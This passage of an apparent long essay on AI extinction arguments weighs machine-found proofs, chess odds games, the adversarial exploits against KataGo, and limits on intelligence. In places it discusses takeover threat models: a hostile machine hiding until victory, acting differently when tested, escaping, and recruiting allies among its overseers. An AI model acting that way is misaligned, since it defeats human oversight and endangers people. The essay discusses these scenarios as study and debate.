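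That one was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These move each point of a space by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens or folds the space locally. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that another polynomial map could then always undo it. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted this in three dimensions with a formula he found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The determinant of his map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

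Anyone who can do the algebra can check the counterexample, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The Jacobian conjecture is false in dimensions three and above, but the two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

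Understanding the counterexample took slightly longer. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the formula at first looked like "a massive miracle", because more than a thousand coefficients all had to cancel. He then traced it to the multiplication of a linear expression by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear expression while the other two form the quadratic. Three starting pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why the map sends three points to one. Tao could verify one remaining step by calculation, but he did not yet have an explanation for it that fully satisfied him.

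Other mathematicians worked just as fast. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the first infinite family of counterexamples to 20 July and a geometric explanation to 23 July. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot as he worked, so machines can also help people understand machine discoveries.

The papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 have been harder to absorb. An unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts, which the company grouped into 372 families of results. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They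 add that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that it simplified his own research, but he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof (summarised in Vedomosti, 2026). Experts had not finished checking it by late November. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the papers' ideas "if and when" they understand them.

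OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, shows how much a computer-checked proof can differ from the one people read. The company released it in September with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. But someone could have studied the paper for a month without learning how the proof in the code worked.

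The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, using several independent checking programs in case one had a bug. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

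A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly 24 years to read the code. A hundred people could divide the work and finish in about three months, but none of them would know the whole argument. This is a limit of time and memory, the only kind that Deutsch accepts. Mathematicians are already looking for shorter explanations, and the Jacobian counterexample suggests they may find some.

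Attempts to explain a result may also fail for a long time. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy, but fifty years later they still have no proof short enough to check by hand. Such failures can't show that a result is inexplicable, since someone might explain it next year. Only a successful explanation can settle whether a result is explicable, so decisive evidence can only favour Deutsch's side.

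### Explanations that come too late

The argument about extinction doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because step 3 requires only that the method be unforeseen. A danger that people are able to understand can still kill them if they don't learn of it in time. For example, carbon monoxide from faulty heaters kills people in their sleep every year. The gas has no colour or smell, and most of the victims could have understood the danger in a minute if someone had told them about the leak.

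Deutsch and Aaronson both assume that people have as much time as they need. If a machine that thinks ten thousand times faster than humans spent a day on a plan and carried it out the following week, people who needed 27 years to follow its reasoning would be dead long before they finished. If Deutsch is right, defenders of the argument should perhaps stop comparing humans to dogs, but they could keep all five steps.

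Universality matters more before a machine acts. If people can understand every method, an honest machine could explain its plan, and people could refuse permission until they were satisfied. With an inexplicable method, they would have to rely on a verdict they couldn't assess. Software like Lean would help only partly, because it checks precise mathematical statements. Someone would still have to translate "this plan won't kill anyone" into a statement that included all the relevant facts about the world, and the Navier–Stokes mismatch shows how hard it can be to keep two versions of an argument consistent even within mathematics.

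Waiting for an explanation would also slow a company down. Experts needed four days to make sense of a formula that fits in a social media post, and weeks after the Riemann proof was released, nobody fully understood it. A company that held back every plan until its staff understood it would fall behind rivals that didn't, so it would be tempted to act on plans that its staff had checked but did not understand.

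## How much superior skill is worth against a handicap

People already hold nearly all the factories and weapons, so step 3 holds only if greater skill can make up for a very large disadvantage in numbers and resources. Chess offers a way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, because the stronger side can start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Players have used these odds games for centuries to make uneven matches interesting.

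### The Elo formula

The measurements rely on Elo ratings. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two players with the same rating each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and every further 400 points makes the odds ten times longer for the weaker player.

Suppose a casual player rated 1100 plays an engine rated 3500. D is −2,400, so −D/400 is 6, and the player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>6</sup>), or about one in a million. Nobody has checked this figure directly, since that would take millions of games. It comes from linking the results of games between casual players and club players, between club players and masters, and so on up to engines, which mostly play one another.

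The formula can also measure a handicap in rating points. If the casual player scores 50 per cent once the engine gives up certain pieces, those pieces are worth 2,400 points in that pairing.

### A casual player against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much superior skill is worth against a handicap by playing Stockfish 14. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, which implies a nominal 1 in 1.3 million chance of titotal winning an even game.

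With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal played ten games and lost only one, a win rate of about 90 per cent. With two bishops missing, the two sides split the four games that titotal describes. With a rook missing, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, and so put the win rate at about 2 per cent. Stockfish won all of the few games it played without a knight.

Titotal beat Stockfish, which started without its queen, simply by taking no risks and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. Once all the knights and bishops had been exchanged, the count was 27 to 18. Titotal's lead had grown from 30 per cent to 50, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is harder to use because it starts in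 a corner and matters most late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and had usually lost the advantage before the rook could do anything.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He had compared humanity to a chess amateur who can't expect to beat a grandmaster and so needn't go into the details. Titotal concludes that some imbalances of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. A hostile machine might face such an imbalance if people discovered it while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. A less intelligent machine that cooperated with people might also defeat a more intelligent one that didn't. But titotal doesn't claim to know what would be the equivalent for humanity of an extra queen, and thinks 30 per cent more people would be far too few, since generals have often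 beaten larger armies.

Four games with two bishops missing are too few to estimate a win rate, but it is clear enough that removing the queen made an otherwise hopeless game easy for the weaker player.

The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weaker players are more likely to lose a piece by accident, so an extra one helps them less. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even though he played without his queen. Humanity's factories and armies would also be less of an advantage if governments used them badly or couldn't agree on how to use them.

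### Playing without a queen

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied similar reasoning to AlphaZero. It put the program's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On that basis, AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. The post concluded that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

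At first, results from actual games roughly matched the forum post's estimate of 1500. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built by volunteers on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and since late 2023 versions of it have played odds games against all comers on the website Lichess. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength without a queen at about 1800 in games of moderate length. That is close to the post's estimate because Lichess ratings usually run higher than those of the international chess federation, FIDE.

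It no longer held by December 2024, when Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reported a rating of 2000 to 2700 for the queen-odds program, depending on how much time the players had. A grandmaster rated 2500 would still expect to score about 95 per cent against the program at 2000, but the program would be the favourite at 2700, its rating in the fastest games. The team also estimated that each point of missing material lowered the program's rating by about 70 points, roughly a third of what the post had assumed for a pawn.

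### What training for odds games changed

An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the best reply. If it starts a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so the engine has little basis for preferring a move that a human would find hard to answer. It may even make exchanges that simplify the human's task. The Leela programmers first tried a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This worked less well when more pieces were missing. The engine's neural network had been trained on normal games and, as the developers put it, seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board.

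The programmers then retrained the network on odds games. Leela played without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players, and the network learned from the results (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2, although each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. No grandmaster had lost an official knight-odds match at that speed. The best previous engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 across three such matches.

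The next improvement came from the search, the part of the program that looks ahead. Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that a longer search can make the engine worse at beating an imperfect player. Against a fixed opponent, Leela without a queen won 23 per cent of its games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent with 800, but only 25 per cent with 20,000. A short search considers many plausible replies, including mistakes. A longer one concentrates on the best reply, so the engine finds the answer to every trap and stops setting them.

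Joshi's remedy freezes the mix of the opponent's replies after a small number of looks. The engine can then calculate its own moves to any depth while the simulated opponent still makes mistakes. With this change, its win rate rose from 37 to 58 to 82 per cent at the same three settings. Against humans online, the odds programs gained about 150 rating points.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, shows the strange style that results. The engine retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and chooses pawn formations that few people have ever played. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. In the long run, a player who picks at random can't be beaten, but also can't beat an opponent who always plays rock. To do that, the player has to choose paper every time, which a clever opponent could exploit.

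Titotal therefore measured how well Stockfish could play with a handicap it was never built for. The results are weaker evidence of how a machine of similar skill would do if it had been trained for uneven contests or had worked out for itself how people make mistakes.

### Grandmasters against Leela

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, played 16 blitz games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a knight. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Other members of the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 per cent with no wins in 80 earlier games against the same version. "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all," Nakamura said of the games, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*.

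Nakamura expected Leela's missing rook to make much more difference, but he lost that match too, as Kaufman (2025) recounts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match played at an even faster speed, in which Leela started without its queen.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 |
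| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 s a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, 2025 | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Felix Xie, 2026 | 3 min + 1 s a move | 32–25 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) doubted that blitz results prove anything, because people in a hurry make silly mistakes. Kaufman, who helps to run the Leela programs, replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games.

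The best answer to Whittington is a match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, where 19 strong players faced Leela Chess Zero. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook, and won 18 of those, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent, against players with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of about 155 points, or a performance rating of 2321. Leela was playing up to a dozen games at once on a home computer and moving at blitz speed.

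The strongest human in the rook-odds games was an international master rated 2463, well below Nakamura's level. Many of the players were teenagers or in their early twenties, so their official ratings may have lagged behind their real strength. Kaufman estimates that in games this long, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. The best grandmasters should therefore win slow games with an extra rook.

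An extra rook wins with correct play, so Leela could win only if the human made mistakes, but small ones were often enough. Lichess scores each player's accuracy using Stockfish's analysis. In Jerusalem, nobody who scored below 97 per cent beat Leela at rook odds, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92. Leela wore down the human's advantage in complicated positions until a serious error made the game close, and then usually won because the human made more small errors.

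In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* reported on a larger handicap, with Leela giving up its queen and its opponent only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize after losing on his first day. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the program. In a later challenge, Leela played without either knight.

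These results support both sides of the argument about extinction. Titotal was right that a large enough handicap outweighs superior skill, as Xiong's win showed. But people who knew both chess and computers well had badly underestimated how large it had to be. The forum post's estimate was reasonable for engines not trained for the task, and programmers overturned it within about a year. Anyone who estimates how much of a head start would keep humanity safe has far less evidence than those chess and computer experts had.

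### The superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Researchers found the opposite in Go, where a weak player beat a superhuman one without a handicap. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program, an adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses.

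Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a closed ring of its own stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo misjudged the safety of these rings and lost all the stones in them, and usually the game. More time hardly helped, since the attack still worked when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move.

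The adversary was weak enough at Go in general that human amateurs could beat it. One of the authors, himself an amateur, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after researchers retrained the adversary, it won 65 per cent of its games against the repaired version from December 2023, with KataGo looking at 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from that attack too. Another new adversary, which used a bigger, oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo looking at 65,536 positions per move. A human can easily deal with all of these shapes. The success rates were lower than those of the original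 attack, so the repairs had probably made attacks harder to find, but they had not removed the weakness.

Critics of the extinction argument see this as evidence that a machine can be far better than people overall and still have a weakness that people can exploit. KataGo had such a weakness even though it was better than humans at Go by any ordinary measure, so a superintelligence might have one too.

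Finding the weakness, however, required a second program that could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo. A company that built a dangerous machine would have such copies and could test them as often as it liked, an advantage no chess player has over Leela. But a machine that could tell when it was being tested might behave differently during tests. If it escaped and kept learning, tests on the old copies would also predict its behaviour less well.

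The attempts to repair KataGo suggest that foreseeing a method of attack may not be enough to stop it. Its developer knew exactly what the attack looked like and had many examples of it, but slightly different versions still worked. If people have comparable blind spots, learning about one attack might not protect them from the next, and nobody could retrain eight billion people in a few months.

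### What carries over from the board

The Leela and KataGo results depend on extensive practice. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself, by Joshi's count, and the Leela odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. A machine could not replay a conflict with humanity millions of times, and limited real-world data might hold it back. It could still practise some parts, however. A system that talks to millions of people every day has many chances to learn what persuades them, much as Leela's network learned where strong players go wrong.

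A chess player knows from the first move that there is an opponent, and can see every piece. Readers who replied to titotal objected that a hostile machine would hide until it had secured victory, so people would never discover it while they still had a large advantage. Hiding would let it reduce its handicap before anyone started to resist. This objection assumes that the machine could gather resources unnoticed for a long time, which is easier with money and computer accounts than with factories. People can also keep secrets, and the machine would have to allow for ones it didn't know about.

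Chess also makes the players take turns, whereas in a real conflict a machine that thought much faster than people could take many actions while a government was still arranging a meeting. Odds games give a rough idea of how much time matters. The Leela Chess Zero project compared its blitz and slow results at rook odds and estimated that humans play about 600 rating points better in the slow games. Extra time helps the side with more pieces because that side mainly needs to avoid mistakes. If the same holds outside chess, humanity would benefit from slowing a conflict down, for example by requiring human approval before any machine could place large orders or change critical equipment.

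Neither side in an odds game may ask for help. Kaufman refused prizes to anyone he suspected of using a computer, because an ordinary engine with an extra rook would easily beat Leela. In the real world, people could use every machine they still controlled. That supports titotal's suggestion about a weaker but cooperative AI, if the cooperative machines were reliable and not too much weaker than the hostile one. The hostile machine could also look for allies, as Cortés did in Mexico, and some of them might be the people or machines that were supposed to stop it.

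A game's rules limit what skill can do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested comparing how rich noughts and crosses, chess and Go are, then extrapolating to richer domains. Skill counts for more in the richer games, so it might count for even more in the real world. This is plausible, but KataGo complicates it, because a richer game also has more situations that a program's training never covered.

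A domain with many possible moves also doesn't guarantee the attacker a way in. In April 2025 Stockfish reached a position against Leela that it evaluated as almost certainly won. The Spectator describes how Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position that the attacker's strongest pieces cannot enter. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves and then sacrificed a rook to break in, but the fortress held. People might be able to defend some things similarly, such as a seed store or a remote settlement that needs no outside supplies, though nobody has measured how well this would work against a machine that could change the rules.

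## How far machine intelligence could exceed ours

Elo ratings measure how far the best chess engines surpass the best human players. General intelligence has no such measure, so anyone who expects a large gap in capability has to argue for it indirectly.

### From an ordinary person to Einstein

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people imagine a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein. He argued that on a scale covering all minds, a mouse and a chimpanzee would come well before the village idiot, and Einstein would be only slightly beyond him. The two men's brains have the same parts and are nearly the same size, and even the village idiot can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that improves steadily will take a long time to reach the village idiot's level but will pass Einstein's soon afterwards, and there is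 no obvious reason its improvement would stop there.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen offers some measurements in support of the idea that human abilities span a narrow range. People can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, and their reaction times also differ little. Yet small differences like these do much to determine who does leading research. Branwen thinks the narrow range explains why progress in AI keeps surprising people. Programs below the range all look equally bad, so observers see no trend until a program enters it, and a few modest improvements then take the program beyond human ability.

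The history of chess fits Yudkowsky's picture poorly. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to beat a person in a tournament game, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 30 years later. The picture has no units, so no one can use it to predict whether a machine will take one year or 30 to cross the human range in a particular skill. Also, if Henrich is right about accumulated culture, much of the distance between the chimpanzee and the village idiot comes from what the man has learned from other people.

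The argument from hardware compares the physical properties of brains and computers, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a processor switch billions of times. Signals travel along the fastest nerves at roughly 120 metres a second and through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, whereas a data centre can be as large as its owner can afford. These ratios don't convert directly into speed of thought, because a neuron does more work each time it fires than a transistor does when it switches. Still, the comparisons make it hard to believe that the brain is as fast or as large as a thinking system can be.

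Machine minds are also easier to multiply than human ones. Noah Smith points out on Noahpinion that the number of human minds depends on a birth rate that nobody knows how to raise much, but companies can add machine minds by building data centres. Copying a file produces a second AlphaZero, whereas a country, as Branwen notes, needs millions of children to choose from and more than 15 years of training to produce a world-class Go player.

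### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence can't be placed on a single scale because it consists of many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable than a person in most other respects. Kelly expects machines to be similarly uneven, because engineers have to trade one kind of performance against another. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anybody, but no single machine beats an average person at everything the person does.

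Stuart Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standard. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. But this doesn't protect chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it. Psychologists have since disputed that chimpanzees have better short-term memory, because people who practise the same task do about as well, but Kelly's squirrel example would support Russell's point equally well.

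The disagreement is partly about what "smarter" means. If we score each mind on a list of abilities, mind A is smarter than mind B without qualification only if A scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Kelly is right that few pairs of minds pass this test. But two minds that fail it can still compete for land or money, and one of them can win every time, because some abilities matter much more than others in such contests. Step 1 is about finding ways to achieve goals and carrying them out, so it requires superiority only in the abilities that decide these contests.

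The point about trade-offs is stronger against a single all-purpose machine than against a system that uses many specialised ones. A language model that plays chess badly can run the chess engine Stockfish. If machines collectively outdo people at most things and one system directs enough of them, their owner's rivals are at the same disadvantage as if they faced a single superior mind.

Kelly also doubts that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. He argues that no physical quantity is infinite as far as science knows, so intelligence presumably has a limit, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Russell lists this argument among those that hardly merit refutation. A finite limit could still be far above human intelligence. Human brains run on about 20 watts and evolved to keep a species of primate alive, and it would be a strange coincidence if those conditions had produced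 the best possible mind. Machines already play chess and Go better than any human.

### Chollet's round ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, raises the same doubt more carefully. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He says that making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, because at some point the ball is so round that further work makes little difference. He accepts that individual humans have not quite reached the bound.

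The ratio comes from an earlier paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which Chollet (2019) proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, after allowing for what it knew at the start. By this measure, a child who plays a card game decently after three hands is more intelligent than a program that plays it perfectly after three million hands.

Alex Towell, a blogger who thinks Chollet is mostly wrong, identifies the upper bound with Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer can carry it out in full, and nobody has measured how close humans come to it. Towell does credit Chollet with some evidence in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. People score about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to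 reward learning from a few examples, and Towell writes that AI systems do much worse. That is no longer true of the original puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5 per cent on them for Claude Opus 5. But this score doesn't refute Chollet, because the model had far more experience than any human solver.

Suppose he is right about the ratio and, as a simplification, that skill equals the ratio multiplied by experience and humans have reached 80 per cent of the best possible ratio. A perfect learner would then gain only a quarter more skill than we do from the same experience. But a machine that learned a hundred times less efficiently than we do, from a million times as much experience, would end up with ten thousand times our skill. Real skills don't grow in proportion to experience, and in many fields the extra experience doesn't exist. Still, the example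 shows that a limit on the ratio need not be a limit on ability, and step 1 is about ability.

Chollet agrees that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but says these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell replies that a notebook lets people store more, but not think about more at once. Someone can write down 500 variables, but still has to compare them a handful at a time, and may never see a pattern that involves all of them. He gives the example of protein shapes, which biologists could not reliably predict until they had AlphaFold, even though they had used computers and databases for decades. Smith makes a similar point about teams, whose members have to simplify an idea before they can pass it on.

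AlphaFold is a tool that people now use. If Chollet's "tools" include AI, humans with tools will keep up with machines by definition, but only as long as the tools work for them. Defenders of the extinction argument deny that we can safely assume they will.

### Irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the nature of real-world tasks, rather than the limits of intelligence, restricts how far machines can surpass us. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". They think chess is unusual because human limitations are severe enough for a machine to far outperform us in only a few real tasks. In many others, they say, the outcome is partly random, and trained people already predict it about as well as anyone could.

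A common way of scoring forecasts shows what they mean. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, a candidate has a probability p of winning an election. A forecaster says q. We score the forecast by the square of its distance from the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that a lower score is better. On average the score will be

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Better reasoning can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the irreducible error. If p is 0.7, the second term is 0.21, so a perfect reasoner will average an error of 0.21. An expert who says 0.6 will average 0.22, and someone who says 0.5 out of ignorance will average 0.25. The expert has already made three-quarters of the possible improvement over ignorance.

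The value of p depends on what counts as "everything anyone could find out". A machine that could read a million private messages that no pollster sees might justifiably put the candidate's chance at 0.95, and the irreducible error would fall below 0.05. Whether humans are close to the limit therefore depends partly on the data available, and the claim that they are holds best where machines and people have access to the same information.

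Narayanan and Kapoor drew a testable prediction from this. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

### Forecasting contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most useful tests of AI forecasting. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, professional human forecasters still outperformed AI, and it projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027.

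For its spring contest, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier they had scored −20.03. The professionals won 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win theirs by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

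On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on building data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

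The Cup doesn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, although taken alone it looks like a defeat for them. Its human competitors were whoever chose to enter, they competed as individuals, and many of the questions had nothing to do with geopolitics. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, lists forecasting among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will.

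The team contests come closer to the prediction, and the latest ended almost level. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead of the bots by 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. AI has caught up with trained humans but has not meaningfully outperformed them, so the prediction has held up to December 2026.

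A draw could mean that both teams are close to the limit of what anyone can know, or that the bots are on their way to surpassing the humans, as Deep Blue was when it lost its first match to Kasparov. The next few contests may show which. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and only one point after that, which might be the start of a plateau, but Wilson finds the last change too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the Future also mentions that bots can't read some web pages that humans can, so they still have easy improvements to make.

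Ordinary human forecasting has left room for improvement. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which the best human forecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The most useful forecasts for an agent that makes plans are about what will happen if it does one thing rather than another, and these contests barely test them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", about a year before, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers at the institute think the systems are still behind the best humans on such conditional questions, but nobody yet knows how fast that will change.

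### Pinball

Chaos is one source of irreducible error that physicists understand well. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where the ball's motion is chaotic, so neither people nor machines can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times.

The trouble comes from the round bumpers. A ball that arrives slightly to the left of where the player expected leaves at a slightly different angle, and the difference widens until the next bumper, where the same thing happens again. Suppose the error grows about fivefold with each bounce. A player who can judge the position of the ball to within a millimetre will be wrong by 2.5 centimetres after two bounces, which is nearly the width of the ball. Now suppose a machine knows the position to within 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the size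 of an atom. After 12 bounces its error is

10<sup>−10</sup> × 5<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 centimetres. The machine has measured ten million times more precisely than the player, and has gained ten bounces. It can't go on to gain another ten, because quantum mechanics sets a limit to how precisely anyone can know where the ball is and how fast it is moving.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns and argue that they set low ceilings on some skills, no matter how intelligent the player is. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. The averages remain predictable, and a superintelligence might well find patterns in chaotic systems that we have missed, but it could not recover the details.

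AI Impacts ridicules a story in which a machine in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a long chain of consequences that ends in factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, with errors that grow large in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. If so, a machine could not find the right words to control a person by testing them on a simulation. Nobody yet knows how much of human behaviour this makes unpredictable. But advertisers and swindlers manipulate people well enough using rough generalisations, and a machine could do the same.

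The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a broader conclusion from such limits, arguing that intelligence matters less the further ahead one has to plan. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people with narrow AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence in long contests. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence, which would produce the same data, and chaos still leaves room to do better at many things humans do badly.

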